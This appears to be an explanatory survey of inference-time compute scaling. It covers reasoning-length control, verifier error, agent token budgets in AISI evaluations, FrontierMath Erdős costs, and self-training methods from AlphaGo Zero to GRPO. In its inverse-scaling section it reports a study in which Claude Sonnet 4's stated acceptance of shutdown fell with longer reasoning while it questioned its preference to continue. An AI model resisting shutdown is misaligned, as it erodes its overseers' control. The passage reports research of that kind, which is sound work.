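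With light use, the small model generally beat the larger one on easy and medium questions. With heavy use, or on the hardest questions, the larger model was usually the better use of compute. An average exchange rate such as Ord's 0.7 therefore overstates the rate on questions beyond the model's ability, where it is close to zero. The comparison also gave the larger model only one attempt per question, although more attempts could have improved its results too.

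Later work also found that no method is best everywhere. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), the best choice depended on the model, the process reward model and the difficulty. With a well-chosen method, a model with one billion parameters outscored one with 405 billion on MATH-500. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) used more than 30 billion tokens generated by eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters. Again, no strategy was always best, and reasoning models differed in whether their short or long traces were better. When the strategy suited the model, more compute improved the results.

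### Making a model reason for longer

OpenAI had shown that o1's accuracy rose with the length of its reasoning, but had not published the method. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to reproduce the effect. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, on 1,000 reasoning traces from a Google model, and then controlled how long it reasoned. They shortened its reasoning by inserting the marker that ends it, which forced the model to answer. They lengthened its reasoning by blocking that marker and adding the word "Wait", after which the model often rechecked its work and corrected mistakes.

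They call this budget forcing. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, it raised accuracy from 50% to 57%, a difference of two problems, with an average trace of about 7,300 tokens. Accuracy rose from 56.6% to 59.6% on GPQA-Diamond and barely changed from about 93% on MATH-500. Accuracy leveled off after the software had blocked the end marker six times, and blocking it too often sent the model into repetitive loops.

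Muennighoff and colleagues saw their result as support for sequential over parallel compute, because a majority vote among up to 64 answers from the original Qwen model never matched s1. That comparison changes both the model and the method, so it can't show which mattered. When they later combined parallel attempts with s1, tree search with a process reward model improved results more than longer reasoning did. At the longest reasoning setting, 12 of the 30 problems overflowed the context window.

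One of their tests gave the opposite trend. They had the model try again until a trace happened to stay under a given limit, rather than forcing a length, and accuracy fell as the limit rose. In an example they examined, the short trace took the right approach from the start, while the longer one kept backtracking. They suspect that traces become long because the model has made a mistake early. If so, long traces can contain more errors without length being the cause, and cutting them short would not make them correct.

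Other teams found that forcing models to reason longer lowers accuracy past a certain point. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) repeated the "Wait" method with mid-sized reasoning models, whose accuracy first rose and then fell. The paper attributes much of the early gain to more varied answers rather than better reasoning. Dividing the same number of tokens among several traces and taking a vote gave more consistent improvements. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes the same rise and fall, with repetitive output at the longest settings. It also cites earlier work by Zeng and colleagues, in which traces grew mainly through self-revision and the number of "Wait" tokens rose in proportion to trace length.

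### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

If a verifier rejects some correct solutions, the model only needs more attempts. Accepting wrong solutions is worse, because extra attempts can't fix the problem. Suppose 5% of a model's programs are correct and pass the tests, while 1% are wrong but pass anyway. If a developer generates programs until one passes, that program will be correct five times out of six, no matter how many attempts the developer allows.

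Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. The original tests served as the verifier, and much larger hidden test suites showed which accepted programs worked. The weaker the model, the more of its accepted programs were wrong. Several models could therefore never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited compute.

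They also considered how much a hidden bug harms the user. If an accepted wrong program does at least as much harm as a correct one does good, extra attempts soon do more harm than good on average, because problems that need many attempts are harder, and a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even if compute was free. For some weak models it was zero, so the user would be better off without the model.

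*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models more often produce wrong outputs that pass a fixed check, which seems to contradict the earlier finding about weak models. The two findings can both be true if the newer one refers to the share of wrong outputs that pass. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but they are more plausible. For example, if a strong model is wrong 10% of the time and 20% of its errors pass, about 2% of its accepted answers are wrong. If a weak model is wrong 80% of the time and 5% of its errors pass, about 17% of its accepted answers are wrong. The paper recommends measuring a verifier's error rate again whenever the generating model changes.

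Giving a verifier more compute can help, depending on how the compute is used. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), language models checked individual steps of solutions to very hard mathematics problems. With longer reasoning, gpt-oss-120b's score rose from 61.5 to 74.6 out of 100, but combining several quick judgements brought no substantial gain. A likely reason, given in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, is that model judges can miss the same errors, in which case a larger panel may accept more wrong answers.

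### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, set out to build tasks on which reasoning models do worse when they reason for longer. In a controlled setup, they asked for more or less reasoning, through instructions and token limits or through a model's built-in settings. In a natural setup, they did not specify a length, collected five answers per question and compared those with shorter reasoning to those with longer reasoning.

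In the simplest task, the model read that it had an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statistics or program code, and had to say how many fruits it had. The answer was always two. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to 85–90% with the statistics and to about 80% with the code. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% in the natural setup when the question included five distracting statements. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and with code as the distraction it improved with more reasoning in the controlled setup. But o3 did poorly on trivial questions worded like famous puzzles. One question described a room in which two people probably share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models recognised the birthday paradox and began an elaborate calculation.

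In another task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73, but as Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied more on sleep and stress. Giving it a few examples of real students and their grades largely corrected this.

The team also tested stated attitudes, such as whether a model accepts being switched off. With longer reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4's acceptance rate fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's rose from 72% to 76% and DeepSeek R1's hardly changed. In its longer answers, Sonnet 4 often questioned whether its preference to continue was real or simulated. Trends on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

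The natural setup compares answers to the same question, which rules out differences in difficulty, but a trace that starts badly may still end up longer. The length test in *s1* has the same weakness. On logic puzzles, all three main models did worse with longer traces in the natural setup. When Gema and colleagues controlled the length, most of o3's changes were within the margin of error, and Opus 4 improved, then declined, then recovered. The evidence that length itself does harm is therefore strongest for Claude models on the counting task. The team found no such decline on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks.

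*Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the natural setup on existing benchmarks. Without added distractions, longer answers were worse on a test of social bias and a set of hard reasoning problems, but better on questions that combine several facts and on simulated customer service. When the researchers added misleading passages, longer answers were worse for every model and benchmark. The distractions also made the traces longer, so this result too may be partly correlation, but it suggests the effect is not limited to artificial riddles.

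Some of the decline may come from how developers train the models. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studied models that answer questions about sound. Before training, accuracy fell sharply as reasoning got longer, and ordinary reinforcement learning gave erratic results. When the training also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, with reasoning traces of only 35–40 tokens, far shorter than those of a model solving competition mathematics.

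Stopping the reasoning earlier is only a partial fix. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that continues after a correct answer and only wastes tokens from reasoning that replaces the correct answer with a wrong one. Shorter traces save money in both cases, but they don't help when the reasoning was wrong from the start.

### Which tasks gain most

Extra inference helps most when the question already contains what the model needs to work out the answer, as a mathematics problem does and a question about an obscure historical date does not. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without access to sources. Longer reasoning did not consistently raise accuracy and often produced more false statements, mainly because the models attempted questions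 they would otherwise have declined. Sometimes they invented details to support an early mistake. Zhao and colleagues argue that a fixed model cannot gain new information about a fact by processing its own output. A proof checker or a program test can supply new information because its result comes from outside the model.

The benefit of repeated attempts also depends on the model's starting ability. Fifty attempts raise the chance of getting at least one correct answer by 87 percentage points if a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time, by at most 10 points if it succeeds 90% of the time, and by almost nothing if it succeeds once in a million. Formal proofs of moderate difficulty can benefit from thousands of attempts because the model succeeds often enough and each proof can be checked reliably. Programs benefit next most, to the extent that their tests are thorough. For mathematics problems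 where only the final numbers can be compared, majority voting achieves most of its gain within about a hundred attempts. Repeated attempts help least with essays, which can't be tested or meaningfully put to a majority vote.

Even on suitable tasks, it is hard to predict what an answer will cost. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) compared nine models on eight benchmarks and found that the number of tokens used varied widely. The gains from extra inference compute also varied with the field and the complexity of the problem.

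## Evaluations of tool-using agents at different token budgets

An agent can use extra tokens to act as well as to reason, for example by opening a file, running a program or testing an answer. Recent agents can make use of much larger token budgets than evaluators normally allow, although the benefit varies greatly between tasks. (A token budget is the most tokens an agent may use on one task before the software stops it.)

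### The agent loop and its cost

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent that runs on the user's own computer. In such a loop, the software sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model writes its reasoning and then a tool call, such as a command that runs a program's tests. The software runs the command, adds the output to the text and sends everything back to the model. If a test has failed, the model can revise the program and test it again. The loop ends when the model writes a final message instead of another tool call.

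Looking something up can give the model information it never learned. A short program can do exact calculations that a model often gets wrong when it works in words. Tests can serve as a verifier during the task, so the agent can check whether a candidate answer works while there is still time to change it.

The model keeps no memory between calls, so the software resends the whole history each time. Suppose each round adds 2,000 tokens, of which the model writes 500 and the tools return 1,500. After 100 rounds, the model has written 50,000 tokens and read 9.9 million, not counting the original request. Doubling the number of rounds would increase the tokens read about fourfold.

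Prompt caching reduces this cost. The provider stores the results of processing the earlier text and reuses them if the next request begins with exactly the same text. *Prompt Caching in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that this can cut the cost of input tokens by up to 90%. With the full discount, the 9.9 million tokens in the example would cost about as much as 1.2 million uncached ones. But small changes near the start of the text make the stored results useless. For example, an early bug in Codex listed some tools in an inconsistent order, so the software had to process the history again (InfoQ, 2026).

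Cached text still counts towards the context window, which limits input and output together. OpenAI notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to one request and fill the window. The usual remedy is context compaction, in which the model summarises the earlier history and continues from the summary. If the software in the example did this at 130,000 tokens and the summary took up 5,000, the model would read about 5.7 million tokens over the 100 rounds instead of 9.9 million. The agent may have to rediscover anything the summary leaves out.

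### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied how much agents gain from larger token budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They added earlier AISI results on two sets of cybersecurity tasks, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks.

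The models could use a command line and Python on three of the main benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 2.0 (varied command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) and FrontierMath (very hard mathematics). They had no tools for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which contains expert questions from many fields, or for HealthBench Hard, a set of medical conversations graded against doctors' criteria.

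The team raised the budgets to between 5 and 30 million tokens per run, counting everything the model read or wrote. The software compacted the history whenever it exceeded 130,000 tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and after each one the software prompted it to refine the answer or try something different. In half the runs, the software also reported whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. In the others, it confirmed only that the answer was saved. Each model made five runs per task in each condition. A run ended early if the model kept submitting equivalent answers.

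The table shows the average gain when the token budget rises from the level usual in published evaluations to the largest in the study. The last column gives this gain per tenfold increase in the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
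| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The FrontierMath result is the least certain because the team had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points amounts to one or two problems. Newer models may also have seen some of these public problems in training.

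The gain on Terminal-Bench is small mostly because the increase in budget was small. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. The usual budget of 7.3 million tokens is a generous estimate, since it is based on the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for a wider audience, starts from one million tokens and reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks. Most of that gain therefore comes at budgets that some published evaluations already allow.

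On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens. But without feedback, every run ended because the model repeated its answer, before it had used up its 10 million tokens. The curve is therefore flat because the models ran out of new answers under this procedure, and it doesn't measure how well they would have done with 10 million tokens of useful work, such as looking up medical literature.

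### Resubmission and separate attempts

Part of the improvement came from letting the models answer more than once. Between the first submission and the best later result, scores rose by 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on Terminal-Bench, 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on HLE. Feedback mattered most on HLE, where resubmission added 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct and 9 points without it.

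The 9-point gain is more relevant to a user with an unanswered question, who has nobody to mark the submissions. Even this is a generous estimate, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct. When they counted only the first or the last submission, the scores without feedback fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. The lack of marking is less of a problem in programming, where a user may be able to run the same tests as the agent.

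The team also estimated success rates with the same total budget split across ten separate attempts instead of spent on one long one, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On HLE, the success rate rose from 42% to 61%, and on HealthBench from 50% to 78%. On the three benchmarks with tools, it rose only 3 to 6 points, and only when the total budget was close to its maximum. An agent that starts again has to explore the files and repeat its earlier tests, so each attempt needs a substantial budget. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

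Restarting may become more attractive at still larger budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) follows four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and rates their solutions in Elo points. The best of ten equally good independent attempts beats an eleventh with a probability of 10/11, which corresponds to a lead of 400 Elo points. A single long run is therefore the better use of additional compute only while a tenfold increase adds more than 400 points. All four systems kept improving, but at the largest budgets each was gaining less than 400 points per tenfold increase across the benchmarks as a whole. Independent attempts would then have improved results faster, provided there was a way to identify the best one.

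Some evaluators limit time instead of tokens. *EdgeBench* (2026) tracks the best result an agent has achieved as it works in an environment that provides feedback. The paper also cites a long programming contest in which agents levelled off while strong human competitors kept improving.

### Comparing the same model with and without tools

AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when agents can check their own work. Its benchmark results only partly support this. Scores rose 12 points on HLE, where models had no tools, but rose almost no further beyond the usual budget on SWE-Bench Pro, where they did. These benchmarks also differ in subject, difficulty and starting budget, any of which could affect the gains.

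McFadyen and colleagues did not vary the tools within a benchmark, so their results cannot separate the effect of tools from the effect of the tasks. A better test would give the same model the same questions with and without tools, at equal cost. That cost would have to include the tool output that the model rereads in every round, and the money saved in runs without tools could go toward longer reasoning or more attempts.

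The closest evidence comes from adding tools to an agent that already has some. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, cites results from OEIS Open, a benchmark of unproved conjectures about number sequences. Researchers tried giving an agent a collection of mathematical papers, and also tried a more elaborate system with persistent memory and the ability to delegate work to other agents. Neither did better than a simple agent with minimal tools. Adding more tools may therefore not help, though the basic ability to run a program may still matter a great deal.

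### What newer models do with larger budgets

A newer model may solve tasks that older models could not, succeed more often on tasks they could already solve, or use fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these three improvements separately on six benchmarks, leaving out the cybersecurity exercise that consists of a single task. They counted a model as able to solve a task if it succeeded in at least two runs. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks and succeeded more consistently on five, but used significantly fewer tokens per solved task on only four.

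Average scores hide some declines on individual tasks. AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. It says the supporting analysis is forthcoming. With only a few runs per task, chance alone would produce some declines, so the figure doesn't yet show how often newer models have lost an ability.

Earlier cybersecurity tests by AISI and the security company Irregular had already shown that larger budgets matter. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, older models typically levelled off early because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. Models from November 2025 onwards could use 10 to 50 times the typical budget productively. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate in AISI's tests by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain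 took twice as many additional tokens as the last.

The agents needed budgets of more than 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of AISI's tasks, and up to 50 million for some of these. In the set of 71 tasks used by McFadyen and colleagues, 8% would be about six tasks. Even with a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. AISI warned that the result might not apply elsewhere, because work by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, suggested that some software tasks benefit less from very large budgets.

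### Longer tasks and faster trends

Larger budgets matter partly because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI studied 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks, comparing the time skilled people need for each task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. Token use rose as a power of human time, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes people twice as long needed about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

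AISI illustrates this with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These round figures should be read loosely, because the first two differ by a factor of a thousand, while even an exponent of 1 would mean that an hour-long task needs only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) reports a similar relation for a collection of math problems solved by programming. For GPT-5.4, the exponent was 0.64, so problems that took people ten times as long required about 4.4 times as many generated tokens. The true relation could be steeper, because the estimate uses only problems that the model solved at least half the time and so leaves out the hardest ones, on which it may have used many tokens without success.

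A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, a simulated network exercise with 32 steps. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates higher spending on longer tasks from higher spending on the same task. An agent's cost relative to a human worker stays the same if it spends ten times as much money on a job that is ten times as long, but rises if it needs ten times as much for the same job. A rising inference bill alone therefore does not show whether the agent has become less competitive.

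The choice of budget also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. AISI measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a human. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, considerably exceeded that trend.

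AISI then repeated the measurement with larger budgets. At 50 million tokens, the trend for models from the past year was about 60% steeper, and the estimated horizon of the leading models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives doubling times of 67–91 days at 2.5 million tokens and 40–50 days at 50 million.

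The trend is steeper with the larger budget because newer models gain more from the extra tokens. Suppose last year's best model had a horizon of 15 minutes with the small budget and 30 minutes with the large one, while this year's has 2 hours and 14 hours. The horizon then grew eightfold (three doublings) in a year with the small budget and 28-fold (4.8 doublings) with the large one, so the doubling rate is 60% higher with the large budget.

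The token budget explains only part of the difference between 4.7 months and 40–50 days. Even at 2.5 million tokens, the newer estimate is much shorter than the older one because it covers only the past year's models. Changing the period therefore affects the result about as much as changing the budget.

The estimates at 50 million tokens are also less certain. In May 2026, the longest task in AISI's set took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, so a horizon of 14 hours lies outside the measured range. AISI had kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens because models without it succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The direction of the effect is convincing, but estimating a precise doubling time at the larger budget would require more long tasks.

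### Open Erdős problems on a fixed budget

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. All were unsolved in August 2026, so there were no known answers to copy. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest. An agent has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check.

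Each agent had a command line, a text editor, mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers. It made one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Of five models, only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any problems. It solved two, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours.

Epoch AI also made further attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and different agent configurations. Across all attempts, it solved five of the 68 problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000:

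| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47–271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154–249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The successful attempts were cheap, and most of the money went to failed ones. The model completed 172 attempts on 56 of the other problems without solving any. Adamczewski and Bloom estimated an expected cost of roughly $10,000 per solution with the $300 limit. Across all attempts, the cost was at least $44,000 per solved problem. Higher spending produced more solutions, but the budgets and the number of attempts both changed, so the results don't show which was responsible.

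The original spending limit was in effect higher than Epoch AI intended. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software used those of an earlier model, which were about half as high. Failed attempts therefore actually cost $545–572. Epoch AI later recalculated the costs and excluded a solution to problem 1 because it had cost $405. The software had also shown the model a larger remaining budget than it really had, which may have affected how the model paced its work.

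Requiring a formal proof adds to the cost. An earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof needed. A model could therefore find the right argument and still run out of money before producing a proof that Lean could verify.

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. The low scores in September were accurate for the models and budgets tested, but they did not mean that the remaining problems were beyond AI.

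### What one budget can show

A model's score at one token budget is useful to someone who will use the model under similar limits, and a score at a small budget can show what is possible for a person with little money. A score at one budget is a poor guide to the most a model can do, because a run may fail because the model lacked tokens rather than ability.

Scores in the Erdős test can depend heavily on the spending limit. Astra solved its first three problems for $218, $247 and $405. Assuming it worked the same way each time, it would have scored zero with a limit of $200 per problem, two with $300, and three with $410.

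Scores at several budgets help to separate the possible explanations. If success is still rising at the largest budget, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. If it has levelled off, more of the same kind of inference is unlikely to help much, although a different tool or method still might. Irregular also recommends calculating the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. The cost per success is high at small budgets, because few attempts finish, and rises again at very large ones, because most of the extra money is spent on attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for practical use, but it may be well below the budget needed to find the model's limits.

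Readers often lack the information to make such comparisons. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 published sources for these benchmarks and found that 42 did not disclose a token limit and 34 did not disclose how many independent attempts the model made per task. Two scores on the same benchmark can therefore reflect very different amounts of compute without readers knowing it.

Testing at several budgets is expensive, but evaluators may not need to run every task at every budget. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites work on HELM, a broad set of language-model tests, in which researchers cut the compute by a factor of 100 to 200 and still obtained nearly the same ranking of models. Evaluators could similarly run fewer tasks and give each a much larger budget. The selection would have to include enough long tasks, because those are the ones a small budget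 cuts off. AISI is also trying to predict performance at large budgets from runs that use less compute. This would be easiest for tasks where success rises steadily and hardest for those an agent solves only near the end of a long run.

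## Experiments that train a model on its own expensive inference

Researchers can measure most clearly what a model gains from training on its own compute-intensive inference in board games, because they can test the network with and without its search. Language models are harder to study because the problems they are given rarely have exact rules and a clear winner.

### AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go without any human games. Its neural network started with random weights. For each board position, the network gives a probability for every move and an estimate, v, of who will win.

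Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one starts at the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus that is large when the network rates the move highly and the search has seldom tried it. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates Q for every move on the path. More simulations go through good moves, so the share that went through each move, written π, is usually a much better guide to which moves are good than the network's initial estimate, p.

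The program chooses its moves according to these shares, plays both sides to the end of the game and records the winner, z, as 1 or −1. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second term, summed over all moves, is lowest when the network's probabilities match those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. The improved network then guides the search in later games. After every 1,000 training steps, the newest network (with search) played 400 games against the best one so far, and it replaced that network in generating training games only if it won more than 55% of the 400.

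After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days. With five seconds of search per move, it reached an Elo rating of 5,185. The same network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search.

The lower rating shows how much the network had learned from search. It is close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program that ran its search on 176 graphics processors and defeated the European champion. After training, a single forward pass could thus nearly match the earlier program's large distributed search. Search during play still made the new program much stronger. By the Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

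Almost all the compute went into playing games. If an average game lasts 200 moves, the 4.9 million games in the three-day run took about 1.6 trillion forward passes. The network trained on 1.4 billion positions, counting repeats, and training on each one took about as much compute as three forward passes. Inference therefore used over 300 times as much compute as adjusting the weights.

The 40-day run took 29 million games. Ord's first paper gives 4.9 million, the count for the shorter run, but his October 2025 version corrects the figure. From 25,000 games per round, he infers 1,160 rounds of amplification and distillation. A better network may have taken over fewer times than that, because each new network first had to win a test match.

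### Expert Iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently developed the same method for Hex, the game Jones later used to compare training with search. They estimate that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much training compute as they did. They call the search the expert and the network the apprentice, and they measure each half of the cycle separately.

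The researchers began with a tree search that used no network and ran 10,000 simulations per move. They trained a network to imitate it on 100,000 positions, then on three further batches of 100,000 drawn from the network's own games. The final network, playing without search, won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied, so in this case distillation caused no measurable loss of playing strength.

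Next they used an imitation network to guide the search, and the guided search won 97% of its games against the original. Running the network halved the search speed, but this loss was small compared with the gain from better guidance, since doubling the simulations of the original search gave a win rate of only 56%. When the team repeated the cycle, later networks playing without search comfortably beat the guided searches used early in training.

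Anthony and colleagues identify two limits on progress in each round. The search can improve on the network only by a limited amount, and the next network may perform worse than the search it learns from. Both limits also apply to language models.

The form of the training data also affected playing strength. One network was trained to predict only the move the search had chosen, while another was trained to predict how the search had divided its simulations among all the moves. They predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. It had also learned which alternatives were nearly as good, so its mistakes were less serious.

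### STaR

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, in a loop inspired by Expert Iteration.

The team first put a few worked examples in the prompt so that GPT-J would write out its reasoning for every training question. They kept the solutions that ended in the right answer and fine-tuned the original GPT-J on them. The improved model then attempted all the questions again, and its correct solutions became the next training set. Each round of fine-tuning restarted from the original weights to avoid overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples so closely that it performs worse on new ones.

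The loop stalls when the model stops solving new questions, because questions it fails add no training examples. For those questions, the researchers gave the model the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then removed the hint from the training example, so that the model appeared to have found the solution unaided. This method, which they call rationalization, is an early form of self-distillation, in which the teacher is the same model with more information.

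The table gives accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers without reasoning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

A version of GPT-3 with 30 times as many parameters scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA after fine-tuning on answers alone. The hints helped on that benchmark but made little difference on GSM8K, where they added only 0.5% of the questions to the training data.

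The filter checks only the final answer, so bad reasoning enters the training set whenever the answer is right. On a question with five options, a model that guesses is right about 20% of the time. Zelikman and colleagues also tried a higher sampling temperature, which makes the model's choice of tokens more random. This produced more correct answers reached by bad reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. The method also needs a model that can already solve some of the questions. It failed with GPT-2, a smaller predecessor of GPT-3, even on arithmetic.

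### Repeated rejection sampling

Unlike STaR, which makes one ordinary attempt per question, rejection sampling makes many and discards the wrong ones. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tested a repeated version on Google's PaLM 2 models, with 7,500 competition problems from MATH and 2,342 programming problems from APPS. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions to every mathematics problem or 64 to every programming problem. Software kept up to ten correct solutions per problem, a limit meant to stop easy problems from dominating. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on these solutions, then used the fine-tuned model to generate the next round's.

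If the model writes solution y to problem x with probability p(y|x), and the reward r is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, the filtered solutions follow the distribution

q(y|x) ∝ r(x, y) · p(y|x)

If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, filtering removes the other 95% of its attempts and makes each correct solution 20 times as common. A student that learned the filtered distribution q perfectly would always solve the problem, but only with solutions the original model could have written. To go beyond those solutions, the student must apply what it learned on some problems to others.

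On MATH, the larger model, PaLM 2-L, gained 6.3 percentage points on unseen problems. Its accuracy reached 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached only 40.3%, so part of the gain came from sampling the improved model. On APPS, results on new problems got worse in the second round, although accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting to the small set of training problems.

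They also compared the model's solutions with human ones, using one solution for each of the same 5,000 or so questions. The model learned more from its own solutions, possibly because they resembled what it would normally write. Hints worked less well because, in early trials, they led to many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning. A model given the answer can write plausible steps to it without showing how to find it.

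### Reinforcement learning with eight rollouts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards updates the weights after each small batch of problems, rather than after generating a whole dataset as in rejection sampling. The updated model then makes the next attempts.

A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Suppose the model writes eight rollouts for one prompt. The verifier accepts two, which get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

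- correct rollouts: (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73
- wrong rollouts: (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58

The update makes the tokens of the two correct rollouts more likely and those of the six wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. Limiting the size of the update keeps one lucky rollout from distorting the model. STaR's filter approximates this calculation but discards the wrong solutions.

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a correct solution contains unnecessary steps, the update makes those steps more likely too, and it takes many other rollouts to correct this.

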